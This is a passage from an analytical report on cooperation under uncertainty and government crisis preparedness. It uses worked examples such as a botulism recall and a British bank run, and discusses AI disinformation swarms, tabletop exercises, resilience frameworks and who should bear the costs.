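which means that the range must be narrower than about 15.8 chips. The students behaved much as this predicts.

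| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss (of 10) | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. Widening the range by another 10 chips removed any chance of avoiding it, although the average number needed was still 150. Players also became much less likely to keep their promises.

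A better forecast might restore cooperation, but the evidence is mixed. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people in Australia play a ten-round game in groups of six. Groups that knew they had to pay in $120 to avoid a loss had a 90 percent chance of avoiding it. Groups that knew only that the target was between $0 and $240 had a 42 percent chance. Some groups learned halfway through that the target was between $108 and $132. They paid in more, and their chance was 61 percent, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Narrowing the range to between $84 and $156 did not help.

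Cooperation held up in a 2020 study by Rocha, Schill and colleagues, *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, in which 256 Colombian fishers played a fishing game in groups of four and could talk to each other. Players caught less when a climate event could slow the recovery of a depleted fish stock. But the critical stock size was fixed at 28 fish, and players were unsure only whether the event would happen, so the study is weak evidence against Barrett and Dannenberg's result. It does suggest that groups who can talk may handle danger better than strangers who can't.

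### Ten supermarket chains

Even when everyone knows what is needed, cooperation can fail because people doubt one another. Suppose ten supermarket chains each expect €20 million in profit from jarred food, and each can spend €10 million to clear and test its stock. If even one chain refuses, people keep falling ill, shoppers stop buying jarred food, and every chain loses 90 percent of its remaining expected profit.

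A chain that pays ends up with €10 million if the other nine pay, and €1 million if any of them doesn't. A chain that refuses ends up with €2 million, because its own refusal guarantees failure. If *p* is the chance that all nine others pay, paying is better on average when

*10p + 1 × (1 − p) > 2*

or *p* > 1/9. A one-in-nine chance sounds easy to reach, but it requires nine separate companies to come through. If they decide independently and are equally reliable, *p* is the reliability of one chain raised to the ninth power. Each chain must then be at least 78 percent likely to pay.

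| Chance that each other chain pays | Chance that all nine pay | Average result of paying | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 63% | €6.7 million | €2 million |
| 85% | 23% | €3.1 million | €2 million |
| 80% | 13% | €2.2 million | €2 million |
| 75% | 8% | €1.7 million | €2 million |

If a chain's confidence in the others falls from 85 to 75 percent, it should stop paying, even though the sauce is just as dangerous and the other chains' plans haven't changed. A fall from 95 to 85 percent would not change its decision. A rumour could break one agreement and have no effect on another, depending on how confident the members were to begin with.

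Real chains would not decide independently. If all ten saw the same rumour, each would know that the others had seen it too, and would have another reason to expect them to refuse.

Too much confidence that others will pay can also make a recall fail if it doesn't need every chain. Suppose nine chains out of ten are enough. Paying is then the better choice for a chain only if each of the others is between about 70 and 86 percent likely to pay. Above that range, a chain does better on average by refusing and relying on the rest. Someone who wanted the recall to fail could therefore exaggerate how well it was going.

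Carlsson's *One bad apple spoils the barrel* examines groups of ten in which everyone has to give enough, as with the chains. The paper explains that uncertainty about the amount needed encourages free riding because each contribution then changes the odds of success only slightly, whereas a contribution towards a known target can decide the outcome.

### Where AI could change the choice

AI could *increase doubt about how much is enough*. Somebody who wants the recall to fail could publish a dozen plausible AI-written analyses, each with a different estimate of how many jars people must get rid of before the outbreak ends. That might be enough to make households wonder whether their own jar matters, even if they still believe the sauce is unsafe. Honest analysts could cause similar doubt if their AI models gave different estimates. AI could also reduce doubt by improving forecasts, but Hurlstone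 and colleagues' results suggest that a modest improvement may not change behaviour.

AI could also create *false evidence of what others are doing*, such as a fake photograph of a rival chain's shelves still full of sauce. This would directly influence the belief in the table above.

Finally, people could have *less reason to expect cooperation* if they no longer trust what others tell them. A neighbour's post about throwing away a jar is less encouraging if readers suspect that a bot wrote it. Talking normally helps people cooperate. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players did better when they could share how they felt and what they expected, even in culturally mixed groups, although committed free riders were unmoved. *Reducing Strategic Uncertainty Increases Group Protection in Collective Risk Social Dilemmas* (2024) also links better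 protection to less uncertainty about what others will do.

### Swarms of AI-run accounts

The most ambitious way to fake other people's behaviour would be to create fictitious people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes a *malicious AI swarm* as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents work towards a shared goal but write in different styles, and they adjust to how people respond. They need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

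People could often spot older networks of fake accounts because the accounts posted the same text at the same time. A swarm could instead post as a shelf-stacker in one town, a worried mother in another and a retired doctor in a third, who all appear to report independently that nobody is returning the sauce. Schroeder and colleagues call the result "synthetic consensus". They expect it to work because people often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it.

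Researchers have demonstrated much of the necessary ability. Schroeder and colleagues cite studies in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones, and simulations in which groups of AI agents developed shared conventions. They also point to the "Pravda" network, which copies pro-Kremlin articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently to get the articles into AI training data. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States.

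None of this shows that a swarm has changed how a population behaves. The article's best measurement of a real campaign is of Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, which people ran by hand. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as "conditional claims" and say the result will depend on how platforms, governments and the public respond.

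A swarm might have more influence in a crisis than in an election, because people usually have settled political loyalties but may have no idea whether strangers are throwing away their jars. A campaign against the supermarkets might work even if it reached few people, because it would have to frighten only one chain out of ten. However, the heads of ten chains can telephone one another to check. Households can't easily check on a million others, but the recall could still work if some of them kept their jars.

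Schroeder and colleagues recommend software that looks for suspicious coordination rather than false statements, so that no official has to decide what is true. But real people also act together in emergencies. If three hundred customers complained about the same shelves on the same evening, the software might wrongly classify them as a swarm and hide a genuine warning. The food agency could reduce the need for such judgements by publishing a daily count, checked by inspectors, of the shops that have cleared their shelves.

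### When a danger reaches some people first

Cooperation is harder when a danger reaches people at different times. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) uses this to explain why workers have not united against AI that replaces them. Artists and writers felt the threat early, while lawyers could still wait and see.

They model a conflict between a movement that wants AI to assist workers and a side that wants few limits on AI. The movement has *m* parts. The other side has *n* parts and *s* times the movement's total strength. The two sides fight battles one at a time, and each victory moves the front line by one part. In the simplest version,

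*movement's odds of winning a battle = n ÷ (s × m)*

If the other side has two parts and is twice as strong overall, a movement split in two has a one in three chance of winning each battle and a 20 percent chance of winning the whole conflict. If the movement is united, its chances rise to 50 percent in each battle and 33 percent in the conflict.

A member agrees to unite if

*increase in the chance of winning × value of winning > cost of uniting*

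If winning is worth €30,000 to a lawyer, the lawyer gains from uniting as long as it costs less than €4,000. The lawyer might still refuse for one of five reasons. *Myopic* members care too little about the future. If the lawyer counts future benefits at half their value, the limit falls to €2,000. *Naive* members underestimate the harm, and *collaborationist* members expect to gain from the other side's victory. *Defeatist* members think the other side is unbeatable. If the lawyer believed it was 20 times as strong, uniting would be worth only about €200. *Complacent* members expect to win anyway.

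The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* provides separate evidence of myopia. It describes an experiment in which people cooperated less when their reward was weeks away, and even less when the benefit would go to future generations.

The model's main conclusion, that unity is best against a strong opponent, depends on how it represents a conflict. In the model, each part of a movement adds one more battle that the movement can lose without being defeated. If the other side had only a tenth of the movement's strength, splitting the movement in two would raise its chance of winning from 95 to 99 percent. It is hard to see why a real campaign would work like this.

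Park and Tegmark also assume that any member can veto greater unity and that everyone who unites bears the same burden. Real coalitions can go ahead without their most reluctant members. Hollywood's writers, for example, won limits on AI after a 146-day strike in 2023, although most people whose jobs AI might later threaten took no part.

Park and Tegmark's historical evidence is limited. They describe Napoleon's first Italian campaign, two other military campaigns, and industry-funded campaigns about litter and recycling. They chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often divided groups lose. They also quote AI company leaders whose remarks might encourage defeatism or complacency, but acknowledge that the remarks don't prove the leaders intended to divide anyone.

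The model is still useful as a list of reasons why people might refuse to help, and each reason would need a different argument to overcome it. A supermarket chain with no sick customers might be complacent about the sauce, and a government far from the outbreak might be myopic about lending antitoxin.

### Rival companies and rival states

Each of the supermarket chains is certain to suffer if it refuses to pay. Many other competitors don't face that certainty, and AI companies may gain by breaking an agreement. Suppose two AI companies have each built a model that could help attackers, and each can either wait for safety tests or release it now. The table shows made-up profits for one company, and its rival faces the same choice.

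| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | €8 million | €2 million |
| Company releases | €10 million | €4 million |

A company earns €2 million more by releasing than by waiting, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore release and earn €4 million each, although they would each have earned €8 million if both had waited. More trust between them would not solve this, because a company that is sure its rival will wait still earns more by releasing.

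A penalty can change the decision if

*chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating*

Suppose a company would gain €2 million by cheating instead of waiting. A €5 million fine would deter it if the chance of being caught were 50 percent, because the expected fine would be €2.5 million. At 30 percent, the expected fine would be only €1.5 million, which is too low. Paying each company more than €2 million to wait would also work, as long as the payer could check that it had waited.

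Barrett and Dannenberg reach a similar conclusion about climate change. They argue that when fear of a disaster is too vague to make countries comply with an agreement, the agreement needs its own means of enforcement, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

The ten supermarket chains could manage with less. If a chain believes each of the others is only 75 percent likely to pay, it should refuse. But if inspectors confirm that two of the other nine have already cleared their shelves, only seven remain in doubt, and paying becomes the better choice. Alternatively, a government could change each chain's decision by offering it about €330,000 towards its costs. The total of €3.3 million is small compared with the €80 million the ten chains would gain by succeeding.

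The chains could also sign a contract under which nobody has to pay unless all ten sign. Signing would then carry no risk if a court could enforce the contract quickly. Competition law often forbids rivals to agree on what they will sell, so a government might have to grant an exemption.

States have no court that can reliably force them to keep a promise, so they depend more on being able to check that others are keeping theirs. Inspectors can monitor nuclear materials because a bomb requires uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce. Biological weapons are much harder to monitor, because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons. Talks on an inspection system for the treaty banning biological weapons collapsed in 2001. AI falls in between. Training the largest models takes data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could find and count, but it is harder to tell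 what the chips are computing or where copies of a finished model have gone.

### AI as a monitor

AI could make agreements easier to check. In 2024, researchers who used AI to analyse satellite images reported in *Nature* that about three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. Some had legitimate reasons, but a government enforcing a fishing agreement now has a better idea of where to send a patrol boat.

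AI could also help rivals share information they would normally keep secret. The supermarket chains might let software on a secure computer search all their delivery records and tell the food agency only which shops received the suspect batch. No chain would see another's prices or suppliers. The chains would still need an independent expert to confirm that the software did nothing else.

Monitoring can damage trust if it accuses honest members. Suppose an AI system checks the ten chains' sales data for hidden stock and wrongly flags an honest chain 5 percent of the time. If all ten are honest and the errors are independent, it still has a 40 percent chance of flagging at least one. If the accusation became public, the others might stop paying. It would be safer to send an inspector before telling anyone, and to start with a small penalty if the inspector finds jars. Many of the communities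 that Ostrom studied did something similar.

### Signs that cooperation is failing

A growing gap between promises and actions is an early sign that cooperation is failing, as it was in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. The food agency could compare what the chains promise on Monday with what inspectors find on Wednesday. Governments that pledge antitoxin could report how many doses have left their stores.

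Pollsters could also ask people whether they have thrown away their own jars and what share of their neighbours they think have done so. Suppose 80 percent have thrown theirs away, but the average guess is 45 percent. People are then too pessimistic about one another, and publishing the true figure might persuade some of the other 20 percent to do the same. To find out whether a swarm caused this pessimism, researchers would have to compare people who had seen its posts with similar people who had not.

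If only 30 percent of people have thrown their jars away, publishing that figure could discourage those who cooperate only when enough others do. The agency shouldn't hide the figure, but it could also publish the reasons people give for keeping their jars. If most say they are waiting for a refund, the agency can fix that.

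## Testing and preparing a crisis response in advance

By the following spring, the botulism outbreak is over and the food agency wants to know whether it would respond faster next time. It could count its inspectors, laboratories and legal powers, but scores based on such lists did a poor job of predicting how countries fared against COVID-19. An exercise gives better evidence, because officials have to use what they have against a clock. A government can run one in six steps:

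1. Choose a plausible scenario that would strain several institutions at once.
2. Work out who would do each of the seven tasks, from noticing the danger to cooperating.
3. Give each task an indicator and a time limit.
4. Run the exercise with ordinary problems, and again with added problems caused by AI.
5. Compare the times and the quality of the decisions.
6. Fix the step that holds up the response most, then run the exercise again.

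### Choosing a scenario

In September 2025, the think tank Demos and the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) asked 30 experts from industry, universities and government to develop four imaginary crises. Demos published the full report in January 2026, and its lead author summarises it in the article *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026).

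The experts considered four crises. The first is a run on Britain's banks. In the second, far-right attackers use a chemical weapon, and deepfakes make a minority community appear responsible. In the third, the legal system breaks down because corrupted digital records leave courts unable to verify evidence. In the fourth, a foreign technology power uses its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services. The experts mapped how citizens, attackers, companies and officials would affect one another in each crisis, then added possible remedies to the maps.

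A government can also use more active methods. Crisis Response Journal's *Can wargaming help* recommends matrix games for exploring conflicting interests. In these games, several players make decisions as a scenario develops. In red teaming, a group looks for weaknesses as an attacker would. In a table-top exercise, officials talk through their decisions and the consequences.

Tabletop exercises, however, are a poor way to measure how long a response would take. An official can say "we would issue a statement" in seconds, even though lawyers might spend three hours reviewing the real one. The most important tasks need a live drill in which staff do the actual work, such as writing the statement and getting it approved.

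### The bank run, step by step

In the scenario, agents of a hostile state gradually spread exaggerated but plausible stories about British banks. Investigators then discover small but real thefts from bank accounts. People online present the thefts as evidence of a cover-up, and the public stops believing official reassurances.

Panic spreads through social media and messaging apps, helped by deepfakes of trusted financial figures. So many customers try to move their money that banking systems start to fail. Finally, one bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, and people take this as proof that the banks are collapsing.

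Seger supports the scenario with a real case from 2019. Metro Bank, which had 1.7 million customers, discovered an accounting error in January, and by May its shares had lost 70 percent of their value, according to Which?'s *Metro Bank share price plummets* (2019). A WhatsApp message then told anyone with an account or a safe deposit box at the bank to empty it. The message led to further rumours, including one that the bank would not open on Monday 13 May, according to Euromoney's *WhatsApp pours fuel on Metro Bank’s PR fire*.

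On the Saturday, customers queued out of the door at the branch in Harrow, north-west London. Business Insider reports dozens of people there, and The Week's *Metro Bank* says hundreds went to branches over the weekend. The bank's shares fell by more than 7 percent early on Monday.

Many Metro Bank customers were worried about their deposit boxes. Their worry was more reasonable than it looked, because the guarantee that then protected up to £85,000 of a customer's savings did not cover the contents of a box (Schraer, 2019, *Metro Bank queues after social media 'rumours'*).

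The case shows that a rumour with some truth in it can send people to a bank within days, even without AI. It is weaker evidence that a rumour can bring a bank down. Even 1,000 people would have been only about 0.06 percent of Metro Bank's customers, and the bank raised £375 million from investors later that week. Its deposits fell by about £2 billion in the first half of 2019, but customers had known about the accounting error since January, so the rumour can't explain the whole fall.

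A far larger run destroyed Silicon Valley Bank in California in March 2023, when customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Rumours spread quickly online, but the bank also had real problems. ESRB (2024), a report for the European Union's financial stability board, says worries about the bank's unrealised losses clearly contributed to the run, and warns that banks are fragile when they rely too heavily on uninsured deposits.

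An exercise about a rumour that a bank is in trouble should include a version in which the rumour is true. Officials who have only practised calming people down would be badly prepared for that case.

### What expert workshops can establish

The Demos and CETaS workshops are most useful for finding connections between organisations that no single organisation would see. For example, a banker and a Treasury official might each assume that the other's institution will speak first. If both attend, they can discover the problem quickly.

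A workshop can't show how likely the crisis is. The bank run requires roughly five things to go wrong in turn: public confidence weakens, the thefts look like a cover-up, panic spreads, banking systems fail, and one bank needs a rescue. If each step had a 50 percent chance once the previous one had happened, the whole sequence would have a 3 percent chance, compared with 33 percent if each had an 80 percent chance. Experts could easily disagree by that much about every step, and a vivid story makes each one seem more likely.

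Seger writes that earlier exercises of this kind were predictive, because they anticipated communication failures during COVID-19 and events like the Southport riots. distillations/constellations' *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026) adds that one scenario from 2018 described a pandemic with speculation about its origin and an overloaded health service. That closely resembles COVID-19, but governments had expected a pandemic for decades, and the same project also imagined crises that have not happened, such as ethnic cleansing. To test whether the method predicts anything, organisers would have to record probabilities and dates in advance, then count the misses as well as the hits.

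The experts found seven areas for action that mattered in all four scenarios. This is weaker evidence than four separate findings would be, because the same group of 30 people produced all the results. A later British study reported by Crest Advisory (2026) used similar methods, with 12 interviews, two expert discussions and three hypothetical crises. It found that hostile groups increasingly exploit weakening trust.

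*UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) describes a CETaS study, based on 25 interviews and a simulation, that counted at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI-related information threats played a role. The count shows that the problem is common, but it doesn't measure how much difference AI made. For example, it includes the Southport murders, after which people invented and spread the most damaging falsehood without generative AI.

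### Giving each task an indicator and a time limit

Mapping the seven tasks often shows that nobody is clearly responsible for one of them. An opinion article in PoliticsHome cites Full Fact's finding that Britain splits responsibility for major information risks among several bodies. Berk's *Designing for Resilience* draws on France, Moldova, Spain and Sweden to argue for a national institution that coordinates the response but is independent of ministers. Such an institution could save time, as long as it didn't become another body whose approval everyone had to wait for.

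The table maps the bank run. The time limits are invented, and a real government would set its own.

| Task | What someone has to do | Indicator | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Connect the rumours with unusual withdrawals | Time from first unusual withdrawals to an alert at the Bank of England | 30 minutes |
| Establish the facts | Count the thefts and check the videos | Time until banks confirm how many accounts lost money | 2 hours |
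| Judge | Work out whether the bank is insolvent or only short of cash | Time until advisers give a written estimate, with reasons | 2 hours |
| Agree | Settle on one public account of the problem | Time until the bank, regulators and Treasury stop contradicting one another | 1 hour |
| Decide | Approve or refuse emergency lending | Time from advice to a signed decision | 1 hour |
| Act | Get money to the bank and keep payments working | Time until cash machines and apps work normally | 3 hours |
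| Cooperate | Persuade customers and other banks not to make the run worse | Time until withdrawals stop rising | 6 hours |

Combining sources can make early warnings more reliable. Tech Monitor describes a report that advises banks to monitor social media alongside transactions. If a rumour spreads but customers don't withdraw their money, the bank may only need to correct it. Large withdrawals without a rumour might have an ordinary cause, such as payday.

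Officials also need to agree in advance on what counts as a national crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. Without an agreed threshold for a crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

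For the bank run, the threshold for raising an alarm might be withdrawals at three times their normal level for an hour at any two banks. Officials could check this threshold against last year's records. If it would have raised the alarm 40 times, staff would soon ignore the alarm. If it would have missed a known emergency, it is too high.

### Running the exercise with and without AI

The comparison needs two versions of the exercise that differ only in the problems AI causes. In the ordinary version, people spread the rumours and officials receive the usual number of calls. In the other, the organisers add cloned voices, fake videos and thousands of AI-written complaints, each worded differently.

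AI can also help officials, so the exercise should test that too. DLR's *AI in European crisis management* (2025) describes an expert report to the European Commission that found AI has great potential to speed up analysis and support decisions in a crisis. The table shows invented results for four versions of the bank run, measured from the first unusual withdrawals to a working rescue.

| | Officials without AI tools | Officials with AI tools |
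|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problems | 10 hours | 8 hours |
| Added problems from AI | 16 hours | 11 hours |

Here the added problems delay officials by six hours if they have no AI tools and by three if they do. AI's overall effect is a delay of one hour, from 10 hours when nobody has it to 11 when both sides do. An exercise that tested only the attack would have overstated that delay as six hours.

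Teams usually get faster with practice, so half of them should face the AI version of an exercise first. In the European exercises, the second round always added a rival AI model that anyone could download and that had few safeguards. This led to a good discussion of how the officials' options had narrowed, but it would not have measured delay fairly, because the officials had already practised for a round.

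An exercise's result also depends on how severe the organisers make the simulated attack. A hundred deepfakes will probably cause a longer delay than two, and either number could be unrealistic. Organisers could base their numbers on past cases. For example, about a quarter of Full Fact's recent checks involved confirmed or suspected AI content, so an exercise in which every falsehood came from AI would exaggerate AI's share.

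Observers should record whether the team reached the right conclusion and how many false statements it repeated, as well as how fast it finished. A team could finish first by rescuing a bank that should have closed. Some rounds should be false alarms, in which the best response is to do almost nothing. Otherwise officials will learn that the exercise always rewards dramatic action.

### How delays add up

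Small delays at several tasks can matter more than one obvious failure. If the harm doubles at a steady rate,

*size of the problem = original size × 2^(days lost ÷ doubling time in days)*

Suppose that in a slower crisis, such as an epidemic, the government loses one day establishing the facts, two days reaching agreement, one day deciding and two days acting, for a total of six days. If the harm doubles every three days, it will be four times as large by the end of that delay. No single task added more than two days, so the officials responsible for each might think they had done reasonably well.

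The same six days can be disastrous or nearly harmless, depending on how fast the problem grows.

| Harm doubles every | Size of the problem after six lost days |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 64 times as large |
| 3 days | 4 times as large |
| 6 days | 2 times as large |
| 30 days | 1.15 times as large |

Many problems don't double. Botulism doesn't spread from person to person, so if the sauce poisoned two people a day, six lost days would mean 12 more patients. Nothing can double forever, either. An epidemic runs out of people to infect and a bank runs out of deposits, so the formula works best early in a crisis.

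Removing one of the two-day delays would reduce the problem from four times its original size to about 2.5 times, while removing a one-day delay would reduce it only to about 3.2 times. But a two-day delay matters only if other people are waiting for that task. If inspectors could prepare while politicians were still arguing, those two delays would overlap, and the total would fall from six days to four without anybody working faster. The step to fix is therefore the one that delays the whole response the most, which may not be the one that takes the most time.

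Governments often don't fix the problems that exercises reveal. Britain held a large pandemic influenza exercise called Cygnus in 2016, but had still not carried out many of its recommendations when COVID-19 arrived. Each fix needs a named person responsible for it, a budget and a date for the next test.

### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

An exercise tests one response to one scenario. In 2025, Milan Gandhi and colleagues proposed a broader assessment, the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) explains its three parts. *Vulnerability* means the background conditions that make a society more susceptible to a particular risk. *Coping capacity* is what the society has in place to absorb a shock, respond to it and recover immediately afterwards. *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term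 measures that make a shock less likely or less severe.

In the bank run, a country is more vulnerable if nearly all payments depend on a few companies' computers. Its coping capacity includes emergency lending and staff who can answer customers' calls. Replacing old banking software or changing the deposit guarantee would increase its adaptive capacity. Some adaptive measures are *transformative*, meaning they change a system in a lasting way.

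The framework was designed for countries, and Gandhi and colleagues applied it to Australia, using cyberattacks and chemical and biological dangers as examples. It could reveal gaps that a single exercise would miss. But it relies on indicators, as the failed preparedness indices did, so a government should check whether its score predicts its performance in a drill.

Simons and colleagues extended the framework to companies that supply AI agents. Of their 16 indicators, four measure vulnerability, four measure coping capacity and eight measure adaptive capacity. The indicators include how much an agent may do without human approval, whether someone can stop it quickly, and whether the company reports incidents publicly.

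A trial of the indicators used 142 relevant passages, found by searching 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords. The documents covered resilience best where it matched the company's product strategy, as with security tools and tests of what agents can do. They contained less on emergency shutdown, compensation for people harmed by an agent's mistakes, and disclosure of incidents.

This is a demonstration of the method, not a verified score for Microsoft. Readers can't tell from public documents whether the company keeps its promises, or what it does without publishing. No one has tested whether companies that do well on these indicators have fewer or milder incidents, and Simons and colleagues suggest that test as a next step.

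### Working out what AI changed

A government can run the same month with and without AI only in an exercise. Outside one, if complaints to a food agency rise by 40 percent, the cause might be chatbots, bad food or a new complaints website. Schmitz and colleagues, who studied floods of requests, relied on government bodies or reputable outside sources to say when AI was to blame, but those sources can be wrong.

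A better method is to compare a service that AI makes much easier to use with one that it barely affects:

*effect of AI ≈ change in the exposed service − change in the similar, less exposed service*

Suppose written complaints rise 40 percent, from 1,000 to 1,400 a month, while telephone complaints rise 20 percent, from 500 to 600. If both would have grown at the same rate without AI, the agency would have expected 1,200 written complaints, so AI accounts for about 200.

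This estimate could easily be too high. If 50 of the people who wrote would have telephoned without AI, calls would have reached 650, a rise of 30 percent. The agency should then have expected 1,300 written complaints, so AI added only 100, half of them from people who would have complained anyway.

The comparison also needs figures from before AI use became common, which many agencies don't have. Those agencies can still start now to record the number and length of requests and the time staff spend on each. An agency can test its own AI tools more reliably by giving them to a random half of its offices for three months and comparing the results with the other half.

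### Comparing the preparations

The University of Edinburgh's Usher Institute (2026) reports that research and policy are shifting from categorising false content to strengthening the whole information environment. The measures this involves vary widely in cost and timescale. Government Communications' *RESIST 3*, a British government toolkit, recommends assessing vulnerabilities first, which helps a government avoid spending money on problems it doesn't have.

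*Platform crisis protocols* are cheap. Ofcom decided in June 2026 that large or high-risk social media services should have a written crisis plan, with a trained team and indicators to watch. Large services should also open a direct line to the police when a crisis begins. Based on the estimates in Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026), a large service would pay £7,200 to £21,000 to write the plan and train its team. A crisis would add £7,200 to £26,000 for the police line and a review afterwards, not counting the moderators' time.

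Ofcom can use the protocols only against illegal content and content harmful to children. False but legal claims about a bank or a sauce would not qualify, and neither would a pandemic unless it had a direct link to such content. Each company decides whether a crisis is happening. Ofcom accepts that companies in a hurry might remove lawful posts, including journalism and political speech. It expects significant benefits but has not measured any. The rules still had to go through Parliament when Ofcom published them.

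*Service audits* identify the offices that a flood of requests would overwhelm. Schmitz and colleagues recommend ranking services by their exposure, then adding digital identity checks to the most exposed. Digital identity lets an office limit each person to one claim and fill in details it already holds. An audit needs only a few people and some records. Digital identity can take years to build, though more than 100 jurisdictions already have some form of it.

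*Reserve staff* help with almost any crisis. If 40 people handle 100 refund claims a day, 10 more who work equally fast would raise that to 125, though they would be slower at first and their own offices would have to manage without them. The food agency could give tax officials two days of training a year in checking receipts, which would free its own staff to follow up reports of illness.

*Fallback channels* keep a service going when its main system fails or loses people's trust. They include telephone lines, paper forms, local radio and cash. Sweden's government advises households to keep some cash at home. This advice is sensible in normal times, but giving it for the first time during a bank run would make the run worse.

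Local news takes longest to rebuild. One Man and His Blog's *Can local news act as democratic defence?* (2026) argues that trust in journalism collapsed along with local news because most people no longer met any journalists. That is plausible, but the internet may have damaged both. Either way, a local reporter who could walk into the Harrow branch and describe what was happening would have been useful.

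| Preparation | Cost | Lead time | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform crisis protocols | Low | Weeks for a company, over a year for new rules | Companies may remove lawful posts |
| Service audits | Low | Weeks or months | The list of weak points would help an attacker |
| Digital identity | High | Often years | Excludes people without documents |
| Reserve staff | Moderate | Months | Takes staff from other services |
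| Fallback channels | Low to moderate | Weeks or months | Needs regular testing, though staff rarely use it |
| Local news | High, every year | Years | Public funding could influence coverage |

A government with one year and little money should probably start with audits, reserve staff and fallback channels. These measures would also help in a flood or a power cut, so the money would not be wasted if AI turns out to matter less than people fear.

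### Evidence for the seven priority areas

The experts at the Demos and CETaS workshops judged which areas mattered most. The table gives some of the better evidence on whether action in each area works.

| Priority area | Evidence on outcomes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Local and regional news | When a Californian newspaper dropped national politics from its opinion pages for a month, affective polarisation grew more slowly there than in a similar city | Whether local news improves a crisis response |
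| Media and information literacy | Short tips helped Americans tell false headlines from real ones, but had no effect in a rural part of India | Whether the benefit lasts and survives panic |
| Content and data provenance | Mostly technical tests | Whether the public uses it |
| Cybersecurity and digital infrastructure | Microsoft researchers found that a second login step cut the risk of a stolen account by about 99 percent | Whether fewer thefts would prevent a panic |
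| AI risk management | Mostly tests of AI models and reviews of company documents | Whether it reduces harm in a crisis |
| Crisis protocols for platforms | Ofcom's reasoning and some existing industry practice | Whether they reduce harm |
| Government and regulatory preparedness | Exercises reveal gaps, and preparedness scores have a mixed record | Whether closing the gaps saves lives |

Cybersecurity has the strongest evidence, partly because stolen accounts are easy to count. News and media literacy have some evidence from experiments, but those experiments studied attitudes and headlines, not behaviour in an emergency. The other four rest mainly on expert judgement.

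Governments can reasonably act on weak evidence, particularly where a measure is cheap. But a government that pays for local news should choose some regions by lottery and compare them with the rest, so that in five years it has better evidence of whether the funding helps.

### Does resilience let companies off?

All the preparations above require the public, or somebody acting for it, to cope better with harmful uses of AI. Critics object that this treats the harm as inevitable and passes responsibility from the companies that build AI to everyone who has to adjust. Simons and colleagues take this objection seriously, noting that technology companies have used the language of resilience in promotional material and in arguments against regulation. They also found that Microsoft, in its guidance, shifts responsibility for using AI agents safely towards its customers.

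The objection is economically sound. Suppose a company could prevent a type of fake bank video for £2 million a year, and the videos do £20 million of damage to other people. The government spends £5 million on preparations that reduce the damage to £8 million. The preparations seem successful because they cut the total cost from £20 million to £13 million, even though prevention would have cost only £2 million. But a company that pays for none of the damage has no financial reason to prevent it.

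In their report on research priorities from the Singapore meeting, Bengio and colleagues made resilience a separate priority because growing numbers of accidents and cases of misuse show that prevention alone is not enough. Misuse is especially hard to prevent when anyone can download the model, since its developer can't take it back. But Bengio and colleagues also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use those methods.

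A government can prepare for a crisis without excusing AI and social media companies if it makes them pay part of the cost. It could charge the large ones a levy, or hold them liable for damage they could reasonably have prevented. After each exercise, the organisers could list the delays that a company could have prevented at the source. For example, if the slowest step in the bank run was checking 60 cloned voices, the government should ask the company that sells the cloning software why it let a customer imitate the governor of the Bank of England.
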